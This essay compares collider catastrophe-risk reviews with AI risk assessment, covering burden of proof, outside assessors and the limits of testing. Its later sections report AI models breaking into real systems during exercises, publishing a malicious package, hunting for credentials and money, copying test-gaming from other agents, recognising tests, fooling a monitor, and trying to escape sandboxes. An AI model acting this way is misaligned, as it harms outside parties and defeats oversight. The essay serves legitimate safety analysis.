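The first version of the RHIC review said that upper limits on the risk of one in ten thousand and one in fifty thousand, based on the Moon's survival, left "a comfortable margin of error". With a world population of six billion, a risk of one in ten thousand would mean 600,000 expected deaths. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz wrote that their result made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. If each ten-year run in that period carried a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point during the fifty million runs would be about 63 percent.

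Kent later guessed how the committee had gone wrong. Its members had worked out that if RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays would have made at least ten thousand dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving would then have been e^(−10,000), which is effectively zero. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a near-certain disaster, but a one in ten thousand risk would imply an average of only one dangerous strangelet on the Moon, and the Moon would have had a 37 percent chance of surviving.

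After Kent's criticism, the committee removed the reassuring phrases and declined to say in the revised review what limit would be acceptable. Kent considered this an adequate scientific correction but a poor public one. As Kent understood it, the US government had approved the experiments based partly on the original version, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version.

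Alvaro De Rújula, who led the CERN panel and co-wrote the supernova paper, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the upper bound on the risk by the world's population. The criticism was unfair because Kent had presented 120 deaths as an upper bound rather than a forecast.

CERN's physicists then stopped giving numbers. Johnson describes a talk that John Ellis gave to colleagues in 2008, at which a listener congratulated him on never having said "probability" and Ellis agreed that this was deliberate. When the astronomer Martin Rees said that the LHC's risk was at most one in fifty million, Ellis obtained a statement that Rees had never made an estimate and did not believe there was any risk. Jos Engelen, CERN's chief scientific officer, told the *New Yorker* that officials had instructions to call the probability zero rather than very small.

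Engelen's reason was that quantum mechanics gives a pen some chance of falling through a table, and the public may hear "not quite zero" as a warning. But the LHC's critics relied on published theories in which this particular machine could make black holes, not on the general point that quantum mechanics allows almost anything. Without a published upper bound on the risk, outsiders also have nothing to compare with the limits that apply to nuclear waste.

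### Objections to a strict limit

Kent considered the objection that the calculation counts an experiment's harms but ignores its benefits, and thought it partly fair. Basic research might lead to a discovery that saves a great many lives, and even a small chance of that could outweigh a risk of 10⁻¹⁵. But the benefits would not justify the supernova ceiling, because people would refuse to accept 120 certain deaths in exchange for RHIC's results even if they knew the full benefits. Anyone who appeals to benefits also has to argue that the risk is worth taking instead of claiming that it is negligible, and physicists had not presented it to the public that way.

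Others feared that such limits would stop much of ordinary life. Kent replied that regulators already use limits of one in a million, and that physicists could almost certainly have lowered the ceilings on RHIC's risk with more theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments. If a limit proved impossible to apply consistently, people could reconsider it then.

Kent's reply underrates the difficulty. Under the formula Ord and colleagues later proposed, an argument with a one in a thousand chance of being flawed can support a limit of 10⁻¹⁵ only if the chance of disaster, given a flaw, is below 10⁻¹². No single argument can meet such a limit unless people have separate grounds for thinking the disaster almost impossible. They arguably had such grounds for strangelets, but those grounds were theoretical, and the ceilings were meant to avoid relying on theory.

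Some people involved in policy at Brookhaven and CERN discussed an "asteroid test", which allows an artificial risk if it is below about 10⁻⁹ a year. The test is based on the natural risk from an asteroid ten kilometres across, which hits the Earth about once in a hundred million years and might well wipe out humanity. The supernova ceiling, at 2 × 10⁻⁹, narrowly fails the test. Kent saw no reason to accept an easily avoidable danger because another exists. Nobody would forgive an industry for killing 10,000 people a year on the grounds that nearly everyone alive today will die within 120 years anyway and the deaths hardly change the total. People are also working on ways to deflect asteroids, so we don't simply have to live with the asteroid risk.

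### Compton's figure and the Compton constant

Arthur Compton's limit of three in a million, if he did state it, is a rare example of someone naming an acceptable level of risk to the whole planet. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, it allowed roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Compton would have accepted those odds for the sake of the Allied war effort, so the limit already reflected the benefits. Kent thought the quotation was probably genuine, because Compton never tried to correct it, and noted that it caused no controversy when the magazine *American Weekly* printed it in 1959.

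Bethe told Kent that the figure was "far, far too large" and that Compton had probably made it up. This is a good reason to reject three in a million as an estimate of the risk, but not as a limit, because Compton could have judged how much risk people should accept without knowing how large the actual risk was.

In May 2025 Max Tegmark proposed in the *Guardian* that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligent AI. His own figure was about 90 percent. Tegmark asked companies for an estimate, which is the part of Compton's story that Bethe rejected, but proposed no limit on acceptable risk. A company that announced a Compton constant of 5 percent would still have to say whether it considered that risk acceptable. Publishing the figure could nevertheless be useful if the company also published its reasoning, because others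 could then dispute it.

AI companies mostly describe such risks in words rather than numbers. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed a report in which Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by two of its models "very low but not negligible". That description could fit a probability of one in a thousand or one in ten million. For a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people, the expected deaths would be eight million at the first probability and 800 at the second.

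Companies also set limits on what a model can do before they take further precautions, and a company and its reviewers can also disagree about whether a model has crossed one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July 2026 was low, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The European Union's Code of Practice gives no numerical limit either and leaves companies to define and justify what risk they consider acceptable.

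### Who has to prove what

In an ordinary civil lawsuit, the person who complains must show that the claim is more likely true than not. This suits cases in which the two possible mistakes cost about the same. Suppose that an experiment is worth B if all goes well, that a catastrophe would cost L, and that its probability is p. Going ahead is worthwhile only if

(1 − p) × B > p × L

which means that p must be below B / (B + L). When B and L are equal, the threshold is one half. If the experiment is worth 600 lives and the catastrophe would cost six billion, the threshold is one in ten million. An objector who had to prove that disaster was more likely than not would lose the case even if the risk were 40 percent.

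It makes more sense for the builder to show that the risk is below the threshold, because the stakes are so unequal. *The Black Hole Case* points out that a judge who wrongly stopped the LHC would suspend a great scientific adventure, while a judge who wrongly let it run would allow the planet to be destroyed. Even this comparison overstates the harm of wrongly stopping the experiment, which might only delay it until physicists had better evidence.

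American courts have not followed one rule. Johnson quotes a 1946 appeal ruling in which the court wrote, about coal mining beneath a railway, that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". In 1997, however, a court in Hawaii weighed costs and probabilities and refused to stop the launch of Cassini, a spacecraft carrying 32.8 kilograms of plutonium. As of 2009, the suits against the LHC had all failed on jurisdiction, so no judge had ruled on whether it was safe.

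If builders had to disprove every fear, anyone could stop any project by inventing a catastrophe. The physicist Nima Arkani-Hamed mocked such objections by granting that the LHC had a minuscule chance of producing dragons that might eat us. Under a workable rule, the objector would first have to give some reason to worry about the specific activity, and the builder would then have to show that the risk is acceptably low.

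### Who does the reviewing

The people who know most about a new experiment usually have an interest in it. All five members of the group that reviewed the LHC in 2008 came from CERN's theory division. One of them, Mangano, had written a paper with Giddings that was the basis of the group's conclusions about black holes. Giddings was expecting a visiting position at CERN. CERN could hardly have found complete outsiders, since about half the world's particle physicists do research there and many of the rest know people who do. *The Black Hole Case* adds that even a witness with no career in physics has a personal stake in surviving the experiment.

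A reviewer's ties don't make the review wrong. CERN helped fund Kent's paper, which criticizes the laboratories as harshly as anything a physicist has written about them. But outsiders who cannot follow the physics need a way to decide how much to trust a review. Johnson suggests that judges look at the reviewers' careers and professional culture, and at how complicated their argument is. Bias could not make a physicist believe that 2 + 2 = 5, but it could influence the many choices of data and assumptions in a long argument. By that standard, the cosmic ray argument against vacuum decay deserves more trust than the long analysis of black holes in dense stars.

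Calogero's opposed teams would at least give somebody the job of looking for danger. Kent also wanted to include people with no stake in the experiment, and wanted everyone to agree on the limit on acceptable risk before the results were in. Setting that limit is also the part of the decision for which physicists are least qualified, because their training lets them estimate how likely a strangelet is but gives them no special authority on how many expected deaths a discovery is worth.

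### Outside assessors at AI companies

AI companies have begun to let outsiders examine their work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that a team from METR was getting access much like an employee's. The company says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. It also says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in a few categories set in advance. It compared the arrangement to the way regulators place examiners inside large banks.

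Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had already rejected the comparison with banks when Anthropic first proposed the idea in September. A bank cannot dismiss its regulator, but Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives METR. Gyges also pointed to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argued that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside from an audit. Particle physicists had the same problem with independence.

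OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations in November 2026, each with a narrower task. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims they will test, including that training did not encourage such behaviour and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. This puts some of the burden of proof on the builder, because OpenAI has to commit to claims that an outsider can find false.

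Mowshowitz and other critics point out that the access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. She also said that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

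Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from a report, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers when a refusal or redaction has limited its conclusions.

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about risk. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had redacted information. But because much of the evidence is secret, outsiders cannot check those conclusions the way Kent checked the RHIC ceilings, whose faults he found by reading the physicists' published papers and examining their assumptions.

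## What tests and past use can show about AI risk

Even an assessor who could see everything inside an AI company would need a way to infer what its models might do from what they have done. The cosmic ray argument allowed this kind of inference for particle colliders, provided that natural collisions matched the planned ones, far outnumbered them and would have left visible traces of any disaster. Advanced AI systems do not occur in nature, but there are three possible substitutes for natural evidence: earlier technologies, human intelligence and the AI systems already in use.

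### Candidates for a comparison

People have feared many earlier technologies, and none has wiped out humanity. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give a formula for a record like this, which they used to ask how far a developer's past successes vouch for its next product. If n trials have all succeeded, and we know nothing else about the chance of success, the next trial will succeed with probability

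(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, a record of a hundred harmless technologies implies about a 1 percent chance that the next one is fatal. But most of those hundred could never have killed everybody. If we count only nuclear weapons, engineered microbes and perhaps one other, the chance that the fourth is fatal rises to one in five. The answer depends almost entirely on which technologies count as similar, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity even between two pieces of software. The record also has a selection effect, since nobody would be here to report a fatal technology.

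Human intelligence is a more worrying comparison. Humans have driven many other species to extinction, often without meaning to, by taking their land and food. Selection effects don't hide these extinctions, because the observers belong to the species that survived. But only one species has ever had human-level intelligence, and we can't estimate a rate from a single case. Humans also arose differently from AI, since no other animal designed us, tested us before release or had a way to switch us off. The comparison shows that a more intelligent species can destroy others without malice, but not how likely AI is to do the same.

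The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people can't be used to derive a probability, because none of them is relevant to whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. It contrasts AI with asteroids, where astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can model how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. They can therefore estimate how often a very large impact will happen without having seen one. A similar estimate for AI would require a known relation between small failures and large ones.

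AI systems already in use are the closest match to future ones. There are so many of them, and people use them so often, that the record of their use could be very long.

### How much a clean record is worth

Littlewood and Strigini were concerned with aircraft, whose critical systems must have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Suppose that a program fails at a constant but unknown rate of λ per hour, so that it runs for t hours without failing with probability e^(−λt). It has already run for t₀ hours without a failure. Someone with no other knowledge could start by treating every value of λ as equally plausible, weight each value by how well it explains the clean record, and take the average:

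P(t more hours without failure) = ∫ e^(−λt) e^(−λt₀) dλ / ∫ e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for a given time without failing has only an even chance of running that long again without failing. After a thousand hours without failure, it has an even chance of running for another thousand. To have an even chance of running for a billion hours without failure, it must already have done so for a billion, which would take one machine about 114,000 years.

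Starting with a stronger belief that a system is reliable leads to more confidence after a test, but almost all of that confidence comes from the initial belief rather than the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but is willing to test for only a thousand, must already believe the system is that reliable before the test begins.

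Now suppose that people have used an AI system a billion times without a catastrophe. The 3/N rule puts the risk at no more than 3 × 10⁻⁹ per use, which sounds negligible. Over the next trillion uses, however, the ceiling on the expected number of catastrophes is

3 × 10⁻⁹ × 10¹² = 3,000

An upper limit of 3,000 catastrophes is too high to be reassuring when one could be enough to end everything. Lowering the limit for a trillion uses to a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe would take 3 × 10¹⁸ clean uses. A clean record is most useful when it covers far more events than are still to come. For vacuum decay, natural collisions outnumbered RHIC's by a factor of more than 10³⁵, whereas people will probably use AI far more in future than they have so far.

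Developers of self-driving cars have the same difficulty, and *CUBICS* (2026) calls it impractical to prove safety against rare catastrophes by counting miles driven. Simulation is only a limited help. Looking back after twenty years, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that fast computers had made very long tests feasible. The main doubt was then whether the simulated tests could be trusted.

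### The test incidents of 2026

The 3/N ceiling also assumes that the system and the circumstances of its use stay the same, and that one use does not affect another. Events in 2026 gave reasons to doubt all three assumptions.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems. All four happened during exercises in which a model attacks a fictional company's computers to find a hidden piece of text. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

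Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository where programmers get most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, its written reasoning described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, which classified 79 percent as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated new evidence as real in only about 1 percent of its reasoning steps.

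Anthropic also replayed the moment before the model committed to its plan, adding stronger signs that the target was real. With these signs, the model wrote that the target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it went ahead about 45 percent of the time with or without them. Only an unambiguous statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package there.

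In four separate runs of an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to that of the fictional company in the exercise. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model wrote that the company's website was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

The rate of severe incidents depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of tests, training and other internal work and found no other cases as severe as the four incidents, which comprised seven runs, or about one in 69 million. An earlier search covered about 141,000 cybersecurity transcripts in which internet access seemed possible, and six of those runs went wrong, or one in 23,500. Anthropic then built a simulated exercise that could not be solved within the rules. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, such as planting a backdoor or breaking into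 an outsider's system, in 82 percent of 150 runs.

These figures are compatible. The behaviour seems to need an unusual combination of circumstances, such as a task that is impossible as set and unclear limits on what the model may attack. The figure of one in 69 million mostly measures how rare that combination has been. If people set such tasks more often, the overall rate would rise without any change in the model. The 82 percent figure also has a weakness, because the AI system that ran the exercise was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

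Anthropic had no warning of the incidents from its tests before release. It had never run an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. In July, the company called the incidents closer to operational failures because the models' reasoning referred to a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the reasoning was biased and the behaviour reckless.

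### New models and recognisable tests

A system's record of safe use does not automatically apply once the system changes. Aircraft software stays unchanged after certification, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out, while companies keep retraining AI models and giving them new tools. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes methods for applying evidence from one version of a car's software to the next, but these methods require some reason to think the new version is an improvement.

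That assumption would have been badly wrong for Mythos 5. In the simulated exercise, the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did something severely harmful in 21 and 22 percent of runs, about a quarter of the rate for Mythos 5. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had practised on tasks that reward a model for accepting that it cannot succeed. Anthropic released the other version, which its employees found much more usable, after tests showed only a small decline, within the normal variation between training runs. It now considers leaving out those tasks a mistake.

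Models can also often tell that they are in a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it ranked a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors.

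Recognising a test matters only if it changes how a model behaves. A model might behave well because it is being examined, or badly because nothing in a simulation is real. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about a third of runs, but only after correctly writing that the environment was a simulation. Those results may therefore overstate the danger. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) raises the possibility that other test results understate it. When OpenAI trained models not to scheme, covert misbehaviour in tests fell, but the models also became more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from recognising the tests.

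For the most serious risks, tests that models can recognise as tests may be unavoidable. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that models probably don't yet do such high-stakes tasks in real use, so they have good reason to suspect a test when given one. It adds that the tests would still be representative if the same tasks later aroused the same suspicion in real use. That is true but offers little reassurance, because Mythos 5 did its damage while treating a real network as fake in its reasoning.

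Some failures would also require a model to have power that no test can safely give it. A company can simulate a power grid and see what a model does with it, but handing over a real one would create the danger that the test was meant to measure. Navaie (2026) argues more generally in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that researchers cannot ethically test a system to destruction when its failure might destroy civilisation.

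### Agents that copy one another

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, and companies increasingly run them in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether a team behaves like a collection of separate agents. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixed each experiment's design and predictions in advance.

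Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The rules forbade writing code to satisfy that test and required agents to report the problem if they could not complete the task honestly. Most of the experiments used the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-luna. Working alone, its agents cheated 7 percent of the time. Agents in teams could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

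Copying explains only part of the rise from 7 to 94 percent. The team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and agents working alone who read that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases. A later experiment used a planted record to separate the two causes. Adding a single accepted cheat to it raised the rate of cheating from 44 to 96 percent for gpt-5.6-luna, and from 9 to 86 percent for the older gpt-4.1. Rejecting cheats only partly solved the problem. After an AI reviewer had rejected almost every cheat, 34 percent of the agents who then saw one in the record still cheated.

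Some invented arithmetic shows what this does to a safety estimate. Take sixteen agents that each cheat 7 percent of the time. If they act independently, the chance that all of them cheat is

0.07¹⁶ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁹

Suppose instead that if any agent cheats in the first round, the record shows the cheating as accepted, and each agent that has not yet cheated then does so in the second round with probability 0.94. The chance that all sixteen have cheated by the end of the second round is about 28 percent. Nobody could have predicted this from any number of tests of single agents.

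Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating grew from 11 to 30 percent over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, compared with 2 percent of the time for the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence of copying than the planted records, because chance and the agents themselves determined who had a cheating neighbour.

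Cheating did not always spread widely. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating in the networks reached only 12 percent. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the study cannot show how often such behaviour starts or spreads in ordinary work.

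Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. In one of the summer 2026 incidents, OpenAI's agents used exploits that other agents had suggested on a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so it is unclear how much they influenced one another.

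### What testing can do

Testing can find failures that nobody had thought of, so that people can fix them or watch for them. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic ran its monitoring systems on the old transcripts and found that one monitor had a weakness that no amount of safe ordinary use would have revealed. It flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's written claim that everything was simulated. When that reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about half.

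Testing can also measure how often common failures occur and put an upper limit on the chance that the next session will show a new kind. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, built on a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 for estimating how likely the next animal is to belong to a species nobody has yet seen. A naturalist who keeps finding new species can infer that many remain, as can a tester who keeps finding new kinds of failure. Li, Hays and colleagues tried their version on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents, which contained 538 kinds of failure. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to establish with 95 percent confidence that the next session had less than a 10 percent chance of showing a new kind.

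This improves on listing failures and hoping that the list is complete. But 10 percent is far above the probabilities that matter for a catastrophe. By the 3/N rule, establishing a ceiling of one in a million would take about three million sessions, even if no new failure appeared in any of them. The method also requires independent sessions and a known, stable pattern of use. Li, Hays and colleagues call the problem "hopeless" if the failure rate can change arbitrarily from one session to the next. Finally, the method ignores severity, so a new way to lose a file counts as much as a new way to lose control of the AI.

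Researchers can also test predictions about larger failures. Anthropic suspected that models that learn to cheat in training become more willing to do serious harm. It trained a version of Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged cheating, then put it and eight ordinary models in a simplified simulation of an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The cheating version carried out the attack in 38 percent of runs, and the ordinary models never did. The result supports a claim about what causes dangerous behaviour, which a count of past accidents could not do.

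AI risk assessment still lacks the relation that makes asteroid forecasts possible. Anthropic measured how often models near the end of training argued their way around a rule in small ways, and these rates can be compared with the results of the simulated exercise.

| Model | Mild cases late in training | Runs with severe harm in the simulated exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.6% | 21% |
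| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.0% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 31% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 33% |

Of the four models, the one with the fewest small failures had by far the most large ones. Four models are too few to establish a trend, and their training tasks differed, but nothing in these results suggests that small failures can be used to predict large ones.

Because of limits like these, Littlewood and Strigini concluded that the software's surroundings should be designed so that nobody has to rely on the software being almost perfect. British nuclear guidelines of the time, for example, never assumed that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so other safeguards had to make up the difference.

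### Sixty years without a catastrophe

Sceptics take the clean record as evidence for their view. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines and set off an "intelligence explosion". El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, replies that sixty years have passed without sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness or misalignment that nobody could fix. He concludes that this absence "demands a Bayesian update toward skepticism".

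Bayes' rule does say when it should:

new odds = old odds × P(record if the fear is right) / P(record if it is wrong)

A record without a catastrophe is certain if the fear is wrong, so its strength as evidence depends on how unlikely it would be if the fear were right. Suppose someone gives a 20 percent probability to the view that present AI is so dangerous that it had a 90 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by now. The clean record lowers the odds on that view from 1 to 4 to 1 to 40, and its probability to about 2.4 percent. Someone else gives 20 percent to the view that AI becomes catastrophic only once it outperforms people at nearly everything, and that the chance of a catastrophe before then was 1 percent. The same record lowers that probability only to 19.8 percent.

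El Louadi's argument therefore works against anyone who expected disaster from the systems people have already used. It has little force against Good, whose prediction concerned a machine that did not exist in 1965. The years since then don't count as safe trials of that machine, because it was not yet in use.

If more capable systems are harder to control, milder control problems should appear as systems improve. Checking for them answers the sceptic's fair complaint that a danger always just beyond present systems is impossible to refute. The record of 2026 is mixed. El Louadi described the models of 2025 as narrow. A year later, Mythos 5 spent hundreds of steps looking for email accounts, a phone number and money so that it could publish its package. METR thought Anthropic's models might have crossed the early warning threshold for automating AI research. But Anthropic found no attempt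 at concealment in the four incidents, no coordination between agents and no goal beyond the assigned task. In separate simulations of tasks that a model could finish only by probing the limits of its test environment, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59 percent of runs, while the later Mythos 5.1 never did.

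## What theory can show about AI risk and how far to trust it

Known laws of physics helped rule out disasters at colliders, but no known law rules out losing control of AI. Some theoretical arguments suggest that AI cannot improve fast enough to be dangerous, while others suggest that capable systems will tend to seek power.

### Whether self-improvement would run away

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) doubts that AI could improve itself fast enough, for long enough, to cause Good's intelligence explosion. In a model Thorstad borrows from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Fast growth usually stops long before becoming infinite. A model published in 1960 implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but the population is now a little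 over eight billion.

Growth slows partly because good ideas become harder to find. For every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Bottlenecks also slow growth. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the rest cannot speed up, the whole process runs only ten times faster. AI research needs chips, factories and electricity, which take time to build however clever the designers are. Thorstad also notes that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and several other tasks.

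*Rebooting the singularity*, by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought and a co-author, defends the possibility of rapid growth. A simple model shows why diminishing returns alone do not settle the matter. Let r be the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency whenever the total research ever done on it doubles. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. That number is always above 1, so research always gets harder. But suppose that AI systems do all the research, and that doubling the software's efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many of them. Each doubling then takes

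2^(1/r) / 2

times as long as the last. If r is 2, this comes to 0.71, and progress speeds up even though every step is harder. If r is 0.5, it comes to 2, and progress slows down. The boundary is at r = 1.

This ratio resembles the safety factor for a nitrogen fire, but here pessimistic assumptions do not establish safety. *Rebooting the singularity* quotes a 90 percent confidence interval from earlier work for one estimate of r. With a misplaced decimal point corrected, the interval is 0.82 to 2.42, so growth could either slow down or run away.

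The model also assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much useful research. A critic of the paper objected that copies of one system would share all its blind spots. Its author replied with a thought experiment about a talented engineer called Ava. A company that hires more people has to accept less able ones, whereas every copy of Ava would be as good as the original and could learn new things. The critic accepted this for a few copies but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would be a "literal groupthink factory". The disagreement matters because, if doubling the number of copies raised useful output by only 41 percent (a factor of the square root of two), r would have to exceed 2 for growth to accelerate.

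Even a sound argument against an intelligence explosion would not show that AI is safe. Thorstad's argument concerns machines far more intelligent than any human, and one author Thorstad cites imagines a gap as large as that between the cleverest person and a mouse. People might lose control of much less capable systems if there were many of them and they were hard to switch off. *Rebooting the singularity* therefore argues that a weaker version of the intelligence explosion hypothesis is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend.

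Results from 2026 also make diminishing returns less reassuring. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that people can solve, and every leading model scored below 1 percent when it launched, according to R&D World. Within months of the launch, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the test organisers' software and 99.9 percent with OpenAI's, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics test.

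These scores show that AI can improve very quickly even while each improvement costs more than the last. The same happened with computer chips, Thorstad's own example. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of chip research fell by a factor of 18, yet the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years because companies spent so much more on research. The scores don't refute Thorstad, though, because a percentage on a test is not a unit of intelligence, and a test with a maximum score of 100 percent can't show whether growth will last.

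### Physical limits on computing

Physical law does limit computers. Thorstad points out that the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, so engineers cannot go on shrinking them for long. There is also a limit that applies to any ordinary way of computing. Erasing one bit of information at temperature T releases at least

kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, uses roughly 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each arithmetic operation. Even if every operation had to erase a thousand bits, a computer at the physical limit would need over 200,000 times less energy.

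Engineers may never get near that limit, and the practical obstacles Thorstad lists could slow them much sooner. But no physical law can forbid machines as intelligent as people, because the human brain already has that intelligence and runs on about 20 watts. The known limits on computing lie well beyond the capabilities people worry about, so they don't protect against AI risk the way the weakness of gravity protected against black holes at RHIC.

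### Whether most goals lead to a search for power

The main theoretical argument that AI will be dangerous starts from the observation that money, influence and continued existence are useful for almost any purpose. A system whose goal is to prove theorems and one whose goal is to sell shoes would both do better with more computers, and neither could finish its work if somebody switched it off. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Bostrom later developed it under the name instrumental convergence.

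Some simple arithmetic gives the idea. Suppose a system must choose between being switched off, which leads to one outcome, and staying on, which leaves it free to choose among nine others. Give all ten outcomes random values, drawn independently in the same way. The best of the ten is then among the nine with probability

9/10

so nine in ten such goals favour staying on. With 999 outcomes in place of nine, the share is 99.9 percent. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general theorems of this kind, which apply to systems that pursue their goals perfectly.

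The theorem is sound, but it concerns goals drawn at random, whereas developers train systems on examples, often including examples of accepting correction. Trained systems also do not pursue any goal perfectly. The word "most" depends on how one counts goals, and the count means little without a theory of which goals training is likely to produce. Kent's objection to the cosmic ray bounds was similar.

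A system can also seek resources without any strange goal of its own, as Claude Mythos 5 did to publish its package. That fits the idea that more resources help with many tasks, but it doesn't show that a system would keep them against people's wishes.

### Early theories of training

Researchers have begun to work on the missing theory. Much of their work concerns reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries many answers and the developer's software rewards the good ones. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, asked how this changes habits that nobody meant to reward. They derived an equation that biologists already use to describe natural selection, the Price equation:

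ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

Here T is the average level of some trait, such as flattery, and s is the amount of it in a particular answer. The weight ω is the probability of that answer after a training step divided by its probability before. Cov is covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, and E is an average. The last term covers traits measured inside the model, whose meaning can shift during training, and is zero for any trait measured from the text.

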